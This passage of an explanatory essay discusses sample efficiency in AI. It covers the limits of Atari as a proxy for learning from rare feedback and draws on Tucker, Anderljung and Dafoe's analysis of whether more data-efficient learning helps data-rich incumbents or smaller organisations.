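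Some systems can't practise and have to learn from records of what others did, as a system for choosing medical treatments might. Dorner expects slower progress there, because better exploration, one of the main sources of improvement on Atari, doesn't help when the data is fixed. Progress in robotics is also hard to measure directly. When Dorner looked, 31 papers had cited one set of benchmark tasks for real robots, but only one of them reported a result on those tasks.

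Learning on the job has the same difficulty. A new employee may see an unusual kind of invoice five times in the first month and then handle it correctly. A model doing the same job gets the same five examples, and its developer can't generate a million more without knowing the company's rules. The model can write notes and read them later, which helps when the lesson is easy to put into words. Epoch AI's board-game test suggests that taking notes wasn't enough for the models of mid-2026, which barely improved over up to 30 playthroughs.

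Twenty minutes of Atari is a reasonable small-scale version of these problems because the learner gets a fixed amount of practice. But the game gives an exact score many times a minute, while an employee may wait weeks to find out whether a decision was right. An agent that met the milestone could still be poor at learning from such rare and unclear feedback.

### Who gains when machines need less data

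Many companies hold an advantage because they have data that others can't get. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) argue that greater sample efficiency doesn't necessarily weaken these companies, because it improves their systems as well as letting organisations with little data build systems that were previously out of reach.

Suppose a useful inspection robot needs 10,000 examples of faulty parts. A small manufacturer has 2,000 and a large one has a million. If learning becomes ten times as efficient, the requirement drops to 1,000 and the small manufacturer can build the robot too, while the large one can build a robot that catches much rarer faults. The small manufacturer gains more if customers will pay for any robot that works, but it may be no better off than before if they all want the best one.

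Dorner notes in a summary of the paper that robotics is where greater efficiency would probably open up new applications for the most organisations. But a company with an early lead could also extend it. A company with thousands of robots at work collects experience from all of them, and Dorner points out that so much data could eventually make sample efficiency less important. A competitor with ten robots would then need a much better learning method to keep up.

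The effect on misuse is similarly uncertain. If a harmful system needs fewer examples, more people can build it. Tucker and colleagues point out that defenders benefit too, for instance by learning to recognise a new type of attack from fewer cases, so the overall effect depends on how much defences improve.

How a system achieves sample efficiency also affects who benefits. BBF gets its results from two hours of play with an amount of computing that a university can afford, so others can copy and improve the method. Fast learning based on pretraining first requires a very large investment that only a few companies can make. A small business can then teach the pretrained model a new task with a handful of examples, but it depends on the developer for access unless the developer has published the weights.
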